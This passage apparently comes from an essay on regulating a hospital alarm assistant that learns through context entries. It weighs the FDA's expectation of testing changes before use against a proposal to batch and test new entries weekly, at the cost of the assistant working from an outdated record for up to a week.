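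The main obstacle is that the FDA expects a manufacturer to test a change before putting it into use, but a new entry in the context takes effect at once. With 200 alarms a day, the assistant would change 200 times a day. The manufacturer could hold new entries back for a week, test them as a batch and add them only if the assistant still passes. This would restore Drexler's sequence of learning, testing and release, but the assistant could work with an outdated record for up to a week after a change on the ward.
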